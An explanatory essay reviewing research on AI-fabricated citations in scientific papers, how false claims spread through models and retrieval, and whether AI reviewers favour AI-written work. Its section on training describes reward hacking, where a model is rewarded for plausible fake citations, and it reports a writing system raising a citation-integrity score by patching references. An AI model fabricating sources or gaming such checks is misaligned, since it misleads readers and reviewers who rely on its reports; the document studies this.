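A model that invents a paper must also invent authors or use real ones. Zhao and colleagues tried to link the names in arXiv references to researchers' publication records. Names in fabricated references were 22% less likely to match any known author. Those that did match belonged to authors with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors in comparable real references. Fabricated references also listed men more often, by about six percentage points, though the team calls the evidence on gender suggestive.

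Citation counts influence hiring and grants, so a fabricated reference can help someone who is already well known, though the effect on any one career is probably tiny. The real references in the same papers also leaned toward prominent authors, which may matter more because real references far outnumber fabricated ones.

### What moderators and reviewers let through

Moderators at arXiv look over submissions before posting them. They don't systematically check reference lists, but they reject many careless manuscripts for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that the share of fabricated references in them had reached 2.2% by August 2025, 4.5 times the share in accepted manuscripts. They estimate that 78.8% of fabricated references in submissions still passed moderation, because arXiv accepts many more manuscripts than it rejects.

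To see what journals catch, the team took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and checked their published versions. They report that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. The true figure could be somewhat lower if some of these references were real works missing from the databases, since authors had no reason to remove those. In PubMed Central, the top tenth of journals by impact had clearly lower rates of fabricated references and the bottom tenth had clearly higher ones, but there was no steady trend in between.

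These figures give a rough value for *c*, the share of manuscripts that review stops among those repeating a false claim. If fabricated references had to pass both arXiv's moderators and a journal, and the two caught them independently, about 67% would survive (0.788 × 0.853), so *c* would be about a third. In the earlier example, where each published copy of a false claim leads to three manuscripts repeating it, *c* has to exceed two thirds for the claim to die out.

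But reviewers may be better at catching false claims than this suggests. Journals stopped only about 15% of the fabricated references, while a single *BMJ* reviewer found 29% of the major errors that Schroter and colleagues had planted. That so many fabricated references got through mainly shows that nobody looked them up, and journals could start checking references at little cost.

### Counting fabrications one by one

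Zhao's team estimated a total. Other teams have identified individual fabricated references, which gives smaller but firmer numbers.

A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University audited nearly 2.5 million PubMed Central papers and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The team checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers (The Decoder, *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*). The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

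Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, gives the audit's other headline rates as fabricated references per 10,000 papers, with about 4 in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026. The audit's other figures are consistent with that unit. One paper in 277 is about 36 in 10,000, so 56.9 fabricated references come to about 1.6 per affected paper, close to the average of 1.4 for the whole audit. The average rate per 10,000 references was only about 0.4, and the two measures are easy to confuse.

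Zhao's team estimated that 8,140 fabricated references entered the same archive in August 2025 alone, twice the 4,046 that the *Lancet* audit found in over three years. Most of the gap probably comes from what each team could detect. The *Lancet* audit covered only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that should lead to the cited paper, and it typically caught invented titles whose identifier led to an unrelated paper. It did not cover invented references without an identifier, so the 4,046 is best read as a minimum. Practical Neurology adds that the audit team estimated how many of the flagged references were truly fabricated, but not how many fabricated ones it had missed.

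Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from three leading computational linguistics conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. A program flagged references that appeared to cite work from these conferences or from arXiv but had no close match in the databases. The researchers then checked the flagged papers by hand, stopping at the first fabrication in each. Twenty papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%) contained at least one fabricated reference. At EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences, the share was 3.7%, and most of the affected papers were in the main proceedings or the companion volume, which both require full review.

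Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) used an even stricter test on research about teaching computer science in *Testing Our Foundations*. They counted a reference as fabricated only if repeated searches failed to find the work and some detail was provably false, such as a page range that didn't exist. At the field's main symposium, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, and 2.3% of the 2026 papers had at least one. These numbers are so small that a few careless authors could account for much of the increase, but the larger audits also found an increase.

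### How a fake reference gets copied

Papers cited nonexistent references before ChatGPT existed. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay traced one that named two real education researchers and looked like a typical AI invention. Papers dated 2019 and 2021 had cited it.

Google Scholar helps fabricated references spread. When a paper cites a work that Google Scholar can't find, Google Scholar may create an entry for it from the reference alone. The next author who searches for the title finds the entry, takes it as confirmation that the work exists and copies it. According to Tay, 41.5% of 97 researchers in another survey said they pasted ready-made reference entries without checking them. Sakai and colleagues warn that a fabricated reference doesn't prove that a paper's authors used AI, because they could have copied it from Google Scholar or a reference manager.

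Since 2024, Zhao and colleagues have found a growing number of references with no real publication behind them. They accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that several papers had cited the same title. Their count would therefore miss a fabricated reference that enough authors had copied, and these copied references matter most for a feedback loop.

### Do the newest models still invent references?

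By late November 2026, a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". Two studies from that autumn provide mixed evidence.

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published biomedical papers and asked models without web search to supply the missing reference with full details. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that didn't exist. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of their responses were correct in every detail.

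Even when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it listed the authors correctly only about half the time. Typically, it gave the correct first author and made up the rest. An audit that checks only titles, like the one by Zhao's team, would miss all of these errors.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, reran 50 well-known tests of language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. In one of the original tests, from 2023, ChatGPT wrote short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely cited fake works, though some other models still did. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the leading models' fabrication rate as at or approaching zero.

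Queen and Zou classify the finding that models fabricate citations as "expired", meaning that no more than a fifth of the original effect remains on the trend line for September 2026. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so a finding can expire while some models still invent many references.

The two studies used different models. Topaz and colleagues tested models released as recently as May 2026, ranging from leading systems to very small ones. Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, fabricated 98.4% of its references. An average across such a varied set is a poor guide to how often the model a given scientist uses fabricates references.

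The tasks also differed in difficulty. A model writing a literature review can choose well-known papers that it remembers reliably, while a model filling a gap in a passage has to find a paper that fits a particular statement. In 50 of the 69 passages, the published reference was itself fabricated, so some of those statements may have no good source.

Refusals also affect fabrication rates. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate in the study by Topaz and colleagues, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Of the answers it gave, 21.3% were fabricated. Declining is the right response when a model can't identify a suitable paper, which happens less often on easier tasks.

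Search probably doesn't explain the difference between these two studies, because Queen and Zou reused the setup of a test from 2023, when ChatGPT worked from memory. But search makes a large difference in practice. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose references from a list of papers they were given, and no model invented more than 1.2% of its citations in the first round.

Searching the open web is less reliable than choosing from a list. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten systems, most of them from 2025 or earlier, and found that 3–13% of the web addresses the systems cited had probably never existed. A Google system that writes long research reports had the highest rate. The researchers suspect that it combined parts of real addresses into new ones.

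These studies suggest that the best models of late 2026 produce few invented references, while older or smaller models without search still produce many. No audit has yet covered papers written with the newest models. The *Lancet* audit ends in February 2026, and most of the papers it covers were written in 2025 or earlier. Fabricated references could keep appearing in print for a year or more after models stop producing them.

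Authors may also check references less as models improve. Suppose half of a model's 100 suggested references are fake, and the author, knowing this, catches 90% of the fakes. Five reach the paper. If a better model invents only one in 100 and the author stops checking, one reaches the paper. The model then produces one-fiftieth as many fakes, but the number in the paper falls only to one-fifth.

The study by Topaz and colleagues also provides some evidence about the feedback loop. If models had learned the published fabrications, they should sometimes have reproduced them when given the same passages, but they almost never did. The titles they generated bore little resemblance to the published fakes, and the identifiers matched in only 0.1% of cases. The models were making up new references, so this error doesn't seem to depend on earlier copies. However, many of the published fakes may have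 been too recent or too rare for the models to learn.

### Does training reward invention?

A model may fabricate a reference because it doesn't know a suitable paper and writes something plausible instead. Training may also have taught it to fabricate. When developers tune a model on judgments of its answers, a judge who likes answers with sources but doesn't check them will reward a fake reference as much as a real one. AI researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to track. If training is the cause, a bigger model won't necessarily solve the problem.

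Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this idea by comparing openly available models before and after tuning, and registered the predictions and analysis before querying any of them. The 900 questions covered US court cases, scientific papers and medicine. Some asked for well-known works, some for real but obscure ones, and some for works that didn't exist, so any citation for those had to be fabricated.

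Fabrication rose from 4.8% before tuning to 56.7% after it. When Naboulsi asked for citations, tuned models fabricated much more often and the three original untuned models fabricated less, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two changes. Tuned models might make more mistakes in longer answers, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for a longer answer without mentioning citations. Asking for citations still had a larger effect than asking for length, by 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 in the registered one.

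If a model fabricates references only because it lacks knowledge, it should treat obscure and nonexistent papers similarly, because it can't easily recall either. Naboulsi predicted that if training rewards fabrication, the increase would be concentrated where the incentive to invent a reference is strongest. This was the most specific prediction, and it failed even after three more models were added.

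Naboulsi also built an automated judge that used only superficial features of citations and had no information about whether the cited works existed. It preferred the tuned models' answers 86% of the time, mostly because they contained more citations. Training a model with such a judge would reward fabrication, but the experiment doesn't show that any developer has done this.

Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". Tuning also teaches models to follow instructions, so they will try to supply citations when asked, even if they don't know any. Separating the two explanations would require comparing models trained with different rewards. The models in this study were also much smaller than the leading ones, and the low rates that Queen and Zou report for GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 suggest that developers can reduce fabrication whatever its cause.

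### Checks and penalties

The *Lancet* audit recommends that journals check references automatically when a manuscript arrives and screen papers already in print. According to Practical Neurology, it also recommends that databases of research misconduct and error list fabricated references as a separate category. The Decoder reports that arXiv has begun to impose sanctions for AI-related errors.

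Automatic penalties would be risky because checking programs can flag real references. If a program wrongly flags 1% of real references, a paper with 40 real references has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). In practice, Sakai and colleagues' program flagged 2,950 papers, of which only 295 turned out to contain a fabrication.

A conference that punished every flagged paper would therefore have wrongly accused 2,655 author teams. Punishing only papers with four or more flagged references would have wrongly accused 18 teams, but would have caught only 59 of the 295 papers with real fabrications. Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties and recommend giving authors a tool to check their references before they submit. Conferences could still use automated flags to decide which references a person should look up.

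The publisher's records can also be wrong. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the record in the digital library of the ACM, a large computing society. In 229 cases, the reference was correct in the paper but wrong in the ACM's copy.

AI systems can run such checks while they write. Rao and colleagues built a small program that tests whether a web address works and, if not, whether an internet archive ever saved a copy. When GPT-5.1 could use it to correct its own answers, the share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

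Penalties and checks will work only if someone applies them to editors as well as authors. Retraction Watch found that at least nine of the 31 references in an editorial by the editors of a higher education journal didn't exist or gave the wrong journal or authors.

### What a false reference means for a paper's findings

A fabricated reference shows that the authors didn't read the work they cited. It doesn't show that their results are wrong. In the invented study of shift workers, the claim about zinc has no support, but the team's sleep measurements are unaffected. An editor could correct that paper by removing the claim, or by finding a real source if one exists. Deleting only the reference would leave an unsupported claim in print.

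References matter much more in a paper that draws its conclusions from earlier studies. Topaz and colleagues report that the *Lancet* audit found a paper on urinary diversion surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. If a review of treatments relied on references like these, retraction would be the natural remedy, because correcting the list wouldn't supply the missing evidence.

A single fabricated reference can still be a useful warning. If one paper in ten has serious problems, and those papers are 4.5 times as likely as others to contain a fabricated reference, then finding one raises the chance of serious problems from 10% to 33%. The 4.5 comes from arXiv's rejected manuscripts and is only a stand-in, because arXiv doesn't reject manuscripts for being false. But it suggests that an editor who finds a fabricated reference should check the rest of the paper more closely,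 without assuming that it has serious problems.

A paper with no fabricated references can still cite real papers for claims that aren't in them. Zhao and colleagues consider this more common than fabrication and harder to detect. Researchers did it long before AI, as in the β-amyloid literature.

Better tools for repairing references could hide unsupported claims. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public comments on preprints, discusses an AI writing system whose score for citation integrity rose from 40.0 to 90.9 after its developers added a step that checked and repaired references. The reviewer argues that this shows how easily a system can pass such a test without becoming more trustworthy. If a repair tool replaced the invented source for the zinc claim with a real paper on zinc and sleep, an editor would lose the one obvious sign that the claim had no basis.

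Checking whether a source supports a claim requires a person or a model to read the source. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports encouraging early results from law. GPT-5, given access to legal databases, checked citations in court documents and caught every nonexistent case and 84% of those whose content the document misrepresented. Scientific papers are often harder to check, because the support for a claim may be in a table or depend on how the study was done. If the cited paper itself makes the false claim, the citation will also pass this check.

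## Do AI systems repeat false claims already in print?

AI systems increase *k*, the number of manuscripts that repeat each published copy of a false claim, if they pick up the claim through training or retrieval and pass it on to people who write it into new papers.

Ordinary false claims are hard to trace through these steps because people can make the same mistake independently. If ten papers claim that zinc deficiency causes insomnia, nobody can easily tell which authors got the claim from a chatbot. The two best-documented cases involve terms so odd that almost nobody would write them by chance.

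### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Vegetative electron microscopy does not exist, although scanning electron microscopy is a common laboratory technique. In November 2022, a pseudonymous Russian chemist pointed out the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper on removing ibuprofen from wastewater. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, then found it in several other papers. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* describes his theory that software created the phrase by reading straight across the two columns of a 1959 article, where "vegetative" appears directly opposite "electron microscopy".

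A mistranslation from Farsi is a simpler explanation for some of the papers. ZME Science reports that the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Most of the papers that Magazinov found had authors from Iran, and the phrase appeared in papers from 2017 and 2019.

Researchers at Queensland University of Technology tested whether language models had learned the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". They gave various models text from the 1950s papers in which the scanning error probably arose, and checked whether the models continued it with the phrase. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, did so, while older models did not, according to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also produced it. The likely source was Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages that many developers use for training.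 The researchers could trace the phrase there only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl among GPT-3's training data. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, call the phrase a "digital fossil" and consider it almost impossible to remove.

This is good evidence that an error in print can get into models, but the evidence that models put the error back into print is much weaker. Nobody has shown that a particular paper got the phrase from a model. Two of the papers came out before GPT-3 existed, and one journal corrected "vegetative" to "scanning", the word a translation error would have replaced. Magazinov suspects that a model produced the phrase and that a network of fraudsters then plagiarized the text. Someone had advertised authorship of the ibuprofen paper on Telegram, which fits his suspicion of fraud, but plagiarists can spread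 a phrase without AI.

Journals did little to stop the phrase from spreading. By February 2025, it had appeared in nearly two dozen papers, of which publishers had retracted one and corrected another. Elsevier defended its use in a 2024 paper on bacterial cellulose because the journal's editor-in-chief accepted it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". The paper's senior author was also an editor at the journal.

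### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up a disease called bixonimania so that she would know exactly where claims about it started. The disease supposedly darkens the skin around the eyes after exposure to blue light from screens. Her team described it in two blog posts and two preprints in early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

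Anyone who read the preprints could have spotted the hoax. At least one included the sentence "This entire paper is made up." The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", and the acknowledgments thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania, a made-up disease, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, which can lead a chatbot to respond as if it exists. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described only the symptoms, chatbots suggested bixonimania after likelier causes such as allergies and conjunctivitis (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*).

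Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show students how material from Common Crawl ends up in a model. But the first blog post appeared only in March 2024, and developers usually need months to train and release a model. The April answers therefore probably came from web searches. If so, a chatbot can repeat a false claim within weeks of its appearing online, without having been trained on it.

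The disease entered a journal that November. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, examined 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes. They found that patients with severe darkening averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for mild cases. In discussing screen time, they called bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited one of the fake preprints. (POM is periorbital melanosis, the medical name for dark circles.)

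Like the invented zinc claim, the sentence was background material, and the patients' measurements didn't depend on it. It also offered a possible explanation for what the researchers had observed, which may have made them more likely to include it. Reviewers at the journal, *Cureus*, let it through. Nobody has established whether the authors found the preprint through a chatbot, an ordinary search or another person.

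The journal retracted the paper on March 30, 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. In the notice, *Retraction* (2026), the editor-in-chief reported losing confidence in the work because it contained three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. The authors disagreed with the decision.

Osmanovic Thunström believes that the journal paper made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That would complete the feedback loop, but she gave no before-and-after measurements in the interview. The false claim was also unusually easy to spread because it used a new word. In April 2024, a system that searched for "bixonimania" could find little except her team's own material, whereas a search for zinc and insomnia would also find real studies. The case shows how quickly an unopposed claim can spread, but not how often AI systems repeat a false claim despite contrary evidence.

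Retrieval can also spread corrections, though not always reliably. Futurism reports that in 2026 ChatGPT described bixonimania to *Nature* as probably made up or a fringe label, then described it as real when asked again a few days later. OpenAI responded that its models had become better at providing safe and accurate medical information.

### Retracted papers

In 2025, many AI systems still missed retractions, which should be the easiest corrections to detect because publishers announce them and databases record them.

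In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate the quality of 217 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted or that had other serious problems. They repeated the request 30 times for each paper. None of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores. The team also asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from the retracted papers was true. About two thirds of the answers were positive.

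That model relied on its training data, which may have ended before some of the retractions. Tools that search the literature don't have this limitation. *MIT Technology Review* tested four of them in June 2025 with questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging, and reported the results in "AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers" (2025). Elicit cited 5 of the 21 papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning the retractions.

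Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and in August it cited only five of the papers. This suggests that the main problem was missing data, which a developer can fix without a better model. The questions came from the retracted papers, so the rates for ordinary questions would probably be lower. The tests are also more than a year old, and other tools may have improved since.

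Even a perfect retraction check can flag a paper only after the journal retracts it. For sixteen months, such a check would not have flagged the *Cureus* paper on dark circles. It would also have missed all but one of the papers in which Retraction Watch found "vegetative electron microscopy".

### When a system reads its own answers

AI systems could also strengthen a claim by repeatedly finding their own earlier answers. Suppose a chatbot answers a question, someone turns the answer into an article, and the chatbot finds that article the next time someone asks. Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this process in *RAG Collapse*. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved documents.

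The researchers started with real web pages that ChatGPT or Google had cited for each question. In every round, a model read a set of references and answered the question ten times. The researchers then had the model expand one or more of those answers into articles, called self-authored references, and made them available for the next round. They did this in three ways. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Chat on 101 questions comparing things such as products or restaurants and 57 editorial questions, such as how to improve a personal brand.

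| Simulation | What happens each round | Rounds | Comparison questions that collapsed | Editorial questions that collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | Self-authored articles replace every reference | 10 | 88% | 91% |
| Replace One | A self-authored article replaces one original reference | 20 | 88% | 95% |
| Search | A self-authored article joins a pool, and the model reads the ten most relevant passages | 30 | 77% | 75% |

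A comparison question counted as collapsed if all ten answers named the same things. An editorial question counted as collapsed if the two answers in every sampled pair were paraphrases of each other. Across all the experiments, which also included models from Google and Anthropic, 1,216 of 1,528 runs (79.6%) ended in collapse, compared with about 8% that met the definition at the start. In one of the larger experiments, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases rose from 22% to 89%.

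Answers also changed in content. When asked for the best video games of all time, the model at first named *Half-Life* in all ten answers, but by the tenth round it named the game in none. When Druck and Smith ran another question nine times, different names remained each time. Chance therefore played a large part in which answers remained, as it does in model collapse during training.

As a control, the researchers ran the process without adding self-authored articles. The answers didn't collapse and varied only as much as they would from random sampling. AI-written text alone didn't cause collapse either. In the Replace One experiments, about 40% of the original web pages for the comparison questions already appeared to be AI-generated, yet only about 3% of those questions had collapsed before the researchers introduced the model's own articles.

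Replacing one reference with such an article caused 22.8% of the comparison questions to collapse, not much below the 28.7% after replacing every reference. The model cited its own articles at a rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human-written ones.

Some of this advantage arose because the articles fit the questions better. Each one expanded a complete answer to the exact question, and GPT-5.2 rated them higher than the original pages for relevance and directness. But when Druck and Smith compared only references with top marks for relevance, directness and organization, the model still cited its own at a rate of 38.2% and the others at 13.3%. They suspect self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own text, but can't tell whether the model recognized its style or agreed with the content.

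### How far this applies to science

Druck and Smith studied consumer and editorial questions and left out factual ones because those should produce the same answer every time. Their experiment therefore measures loss of variety, and answers that become less varied aren't necessarily false. On many scientific questions, a reader should want ten answers to agree.

Loss of variety is dangerous when it removes the evidence against a false claim. Suppose 100 papers discuss zinc and insomnia, and only one contradicts a false claim about them. A system that retrieves ten of these papers at random has a 10% chance of including that one. A model trained on all 100 would at least be exposed to it, while a retrieval system's answer can depend entirely on the few documents it retrieves.

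The simulations also added no new human writing. Real search results change as people publish, and in science some of the new papers contain new measurements. Druck and Smith left this out because it would have required many more assumptions, and they argue that AI-written text will make up a growing share of the web anyway. They work at Graphite, a marketing firm whose clients have an interest in what chatbots recommend, which helps explain the choice of questions. They published their raw data, so others can check the analysis.

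An ordinary research paper also differs from a self-authored article. The study of shift workers mentions zinc in one sentence and is otherwise about sleep, so it is a poor match for a question about zinc. A review article is much more like a self-authored article, because its author sets out to answer the kind of question that later readers will ask. If researchers use a model to write reviews and later ask similar models about the same subjects, those reviews could have far more influence than their number suggests. The four reviews that spread the β-amyloid claim had that kind of influence without any AI.

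Filtering out AI-written documents would be a poor remedy in science. Most recent biomedical papers show signs of AI assistance, so a strict filter would remove them along with their new data. It would also miss a paper whose author took a claim from a chatbot and put it in their own words. Druck and Smith suggest removing near-duplicates from search results, but this helps only if the remaining documents reflect any conflicts in the evidence.

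### Do search systems favor AI-written text?

A retrieval system has to select documents before a model can cite them. In Druck and Smith's Search simulation, self-authored articles came up more often than their share of the pool would predict. The researchers suspect that these articles matched the questions more closely in meaning.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, ran a better test of whether AI writing itself gives a document an advantage in search. They had language models rewrite human-written passages, including scientific abstracts, without changing their meaning, then ran searches on a collection containing both versions. Search systems that compare texts by meaning tended to rank the AI version above the human one, but older systems that match keywords did not. The researchers suggest that AI prose is more focused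 and has less irrelevant detail, which makes its meaning easier to match to a question.

Such a bias can affect accuracy even though AI polishing should help a correct paper as much as an incorrect one. Evidence against an old belief is often in old papers that nobody has polished with a model, like the six that contradicted the β-amyloid claim. A newer paper that repeats the belief could rank above them because of its prose.

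How much this matters depends on the tool. A scholarly search engine may also rank papers by citation count, publication date and journal, and each of those can strengthen or weaken the effect. Citation counts would have pushed the rarely cited contrary papers on β-amyloid even further down the results.

### Several models sharing one database

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, tested what happens when models from different companies read one another's output. Using a mix of models might seem to protect against one model's mistakes. They used three small models, from Meta in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. The shared database began with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies, of which seven were positive, seven neutral and six negative.

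In each round, every model read a random half of the database and wrote one sentence about the future of Bitcoin. The researchers had each model answer 40 times to measure its range of opinions, then added one answer per model to the database. After *t* rounds, the synthetic share of the database was

3*t*/(20 + 3*t*).

AI-written posts therefore made up a majority of the database after seven rounds and 90% after 60. Over the 60 rounds, a measure of the distance between the models' average answers fell from more than 20 to about 5. Each model's answers also became less varied, and by the end all three models gave nearly the same answers.

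The researchers kept all the original posts. Keeping old data limits the damage in training, but here it didn't preserve the differences between the models, because new posts soon outnumbered old ones in what the models read. Wang and colleagues expect some difference to remain permanently, because each model's initial training was different.

The experiment used one question about an uncertain future, and the models received no new information about Bitcoin while it ran. They also read posts at random, whereas a search engine would choose the most relevant ones. The experiment doesn't show that the models became less accurate. In science, models from different companies could come to share errors by reading the same AI-assisted papers. A second model would then be less useful for checking the first, which would lower *c*, the share of false claims that review stops, as well as raise *k*.

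### Fabricated references that didn't come back

The best evidence against a closed loop comes from fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues gave models 50 passages that had been published with a fabricated reference, and the identifiers the models gave matched the published fakes only 0.1% of the time. But many of those fakes may have been too rare or too recent for the models to learn.

GPT-3 did reproduce "vegetative electron microscopy" from text that had been available for much longer. A three-word phrase is also easier to learn than a full reference with a title, authors and an eight-digit identifier. A false claim has a further advantage over both, because a model can learn it from many different wordings, such as nineteen papers that each describe the supposed effect of zinc in their own way. The result for references is therefore weak evidence about popular false claims.

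We can infer even less from it about retrieval, because the models had no web access. A system that searches the web doesn't need to have memorized a paper and can repeat a claim that appears in only one place, as chatbots did with bixonimania.

Researchers could test retrieval by giving the same 50 passages to systems with web search. If those systems returned the published fakes much more often than 0.1% of the time, search would be leading them to repeat errors that training alone had not. To learn whether the errors reach new papers, researchers would also have to record what authors copied from the systems' answers and what reviewers removed.

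## Do AI reviewers favor AI-written papers?

Review stops a share, *c*, of the manuscripts that repeat a false claim. If AI reviewers go easier on AI-written papers, *c* would fall.

### Four explanations for a high score

An AI reviewer might give AI-written papers higher scores than human reviewers do for several reasons. It may favor its own text or text like it, which is called self-preference. It may favor a prose style that models often produce but that people can write too. It may score every paper leniently. Or the AI-written papers may be better.

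These explanations lead to different predictions. If style is the cause, a human-written paper should score higher after a model rewords it without changing the content. If the reviewer is lenient, human-written papers should benefit as well. If the AI-written papers are better, experts who don't know who wrote them should prefer them too. If a model favors its own papers, it should rate them higher than another company's model does.

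To separate leniency from favoritism, researchers need scores from human and AI reviewers on both human and AI papers. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) collected such scores from ICLR 2024 and 2025. They counted a paper or review as AI-assisted if its word frequencies suggested that a model wrote more than 15% of the text. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

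| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviewers gave higher scores to both kinds of paper, which suggests leniency. The extra benefit to AI-assisted papers is called the interaction effect:

(4.78 − 4.15) − (5.37 − 5.12) = 0.38 points.

Leniency toward weak papers can produce this apparent favoritism on its own. Suppose AI-assisted reviewers add 0.6 points to every weak paper and nothing to strong ones, whoever wrote them. If 80% of AI-assisted papers and 40% of human papers are weak, the average gain is 0.48 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.24 for human ones. The interaction effect is the difference, 0.24 points, even though no reviewer treated two equally good papers differently.

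### Does the favor survive a control for quality?

Sharma and colleagues compared the human and AI-assisted review scores for each of 10,945 papers that had received both. Most of the interaction effect disappeared, and the remaining 0.096 points was small enough that chance could plausibly explain it.

They also sorted papers by quality, using one human review of each paper as the measure and leaving that review out of the comparison. AI-assisted reviews averaged 0.4 to 0.5 points above human ones for the weakest papers, with almost no difference for good papers. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest, so they benefited more from the leniency. Within each quality group, the same-paper comparison found no significant favoritism toward AI-assisted papers.

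The researchers conclude that the apparent favoritism was leniency. That is the most likely explanation, but the data can't rule out a modest preference. The two middle groups contained only 66 and 65 AI-assisted papers, and a separate analysis comparing scores across papers in those groups still found an interaction effect of about 0.5. These middling papers are also the ones whose acceptance is most in doubt.

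All these reviews came from people who had used AI to some degree. To see what a model does alone, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review a sample of papers. It gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7, regardless of quality. A reviewer who gives every paper the same score will seem to favor whichever group people score lowest. Among all ICLR 2025 submissions, GPT-4o seemed to favor AI-assisted papers by 0.625 points, but the difference disappeared among accepted papers.

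The same model was stricter than the conference when it acted as area chair. Given the human reviews of 230 papers, it recommended accepting 44, while the conference had accepted 107. Leniency therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

Sharma and colleagues worried that ICML 2026 would let in more weak AI-assisted papers by matching authors who tolerate AI reviewing with reviewers who want to use it. In the organizers' trial that year, the matching hardly changed acceptance rates, though many reviewers ignored the rules.

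### A simulated conference

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, built a simulated conference in which one AI system writes and revises papers and another reviews them. They started with 100 human-written ICLR submissions on ten topics. For each one, the writing system used the paper's keywords to write a competing paper on the same subject. It searched the literature, chose an idea and designed an experiment, but it predicted the results instead of running the experiment. The researchers capped any improvement it reported at the improvement reported in the matching human paper.

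The reviewing system imitated the whole review process, with three reviewers, a reply from the authors, revised scores and an area chair. It accepted papers with an average score of at least 6. The researchers posted the study in October 2025 and later repeated it with reviewer models from 2026, which gave the scores in the table.

| Reviewer model | Human papers, average score | AI papers, average score | Human papers accepted | AI papers accepted |
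|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

All three models gave the AI papers higher scores, by 0.14 to 0.33 points. It's unlikely that the models were simply favoring their own writing, because the writing system ran on DeepSeek models and the largest gap in scores came from GPT-5.5. Style explains more of the gap, since human papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 when a model reworded 40% of their text without changing the results.

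The AI reviewers accepted more than half of the AI-written papers. Real quality is a poor explanation for this, since every result in those papers was invented. The reviewers saw only the manuscripts and had no code to run, so human reviewers might have missed the fabrication too.

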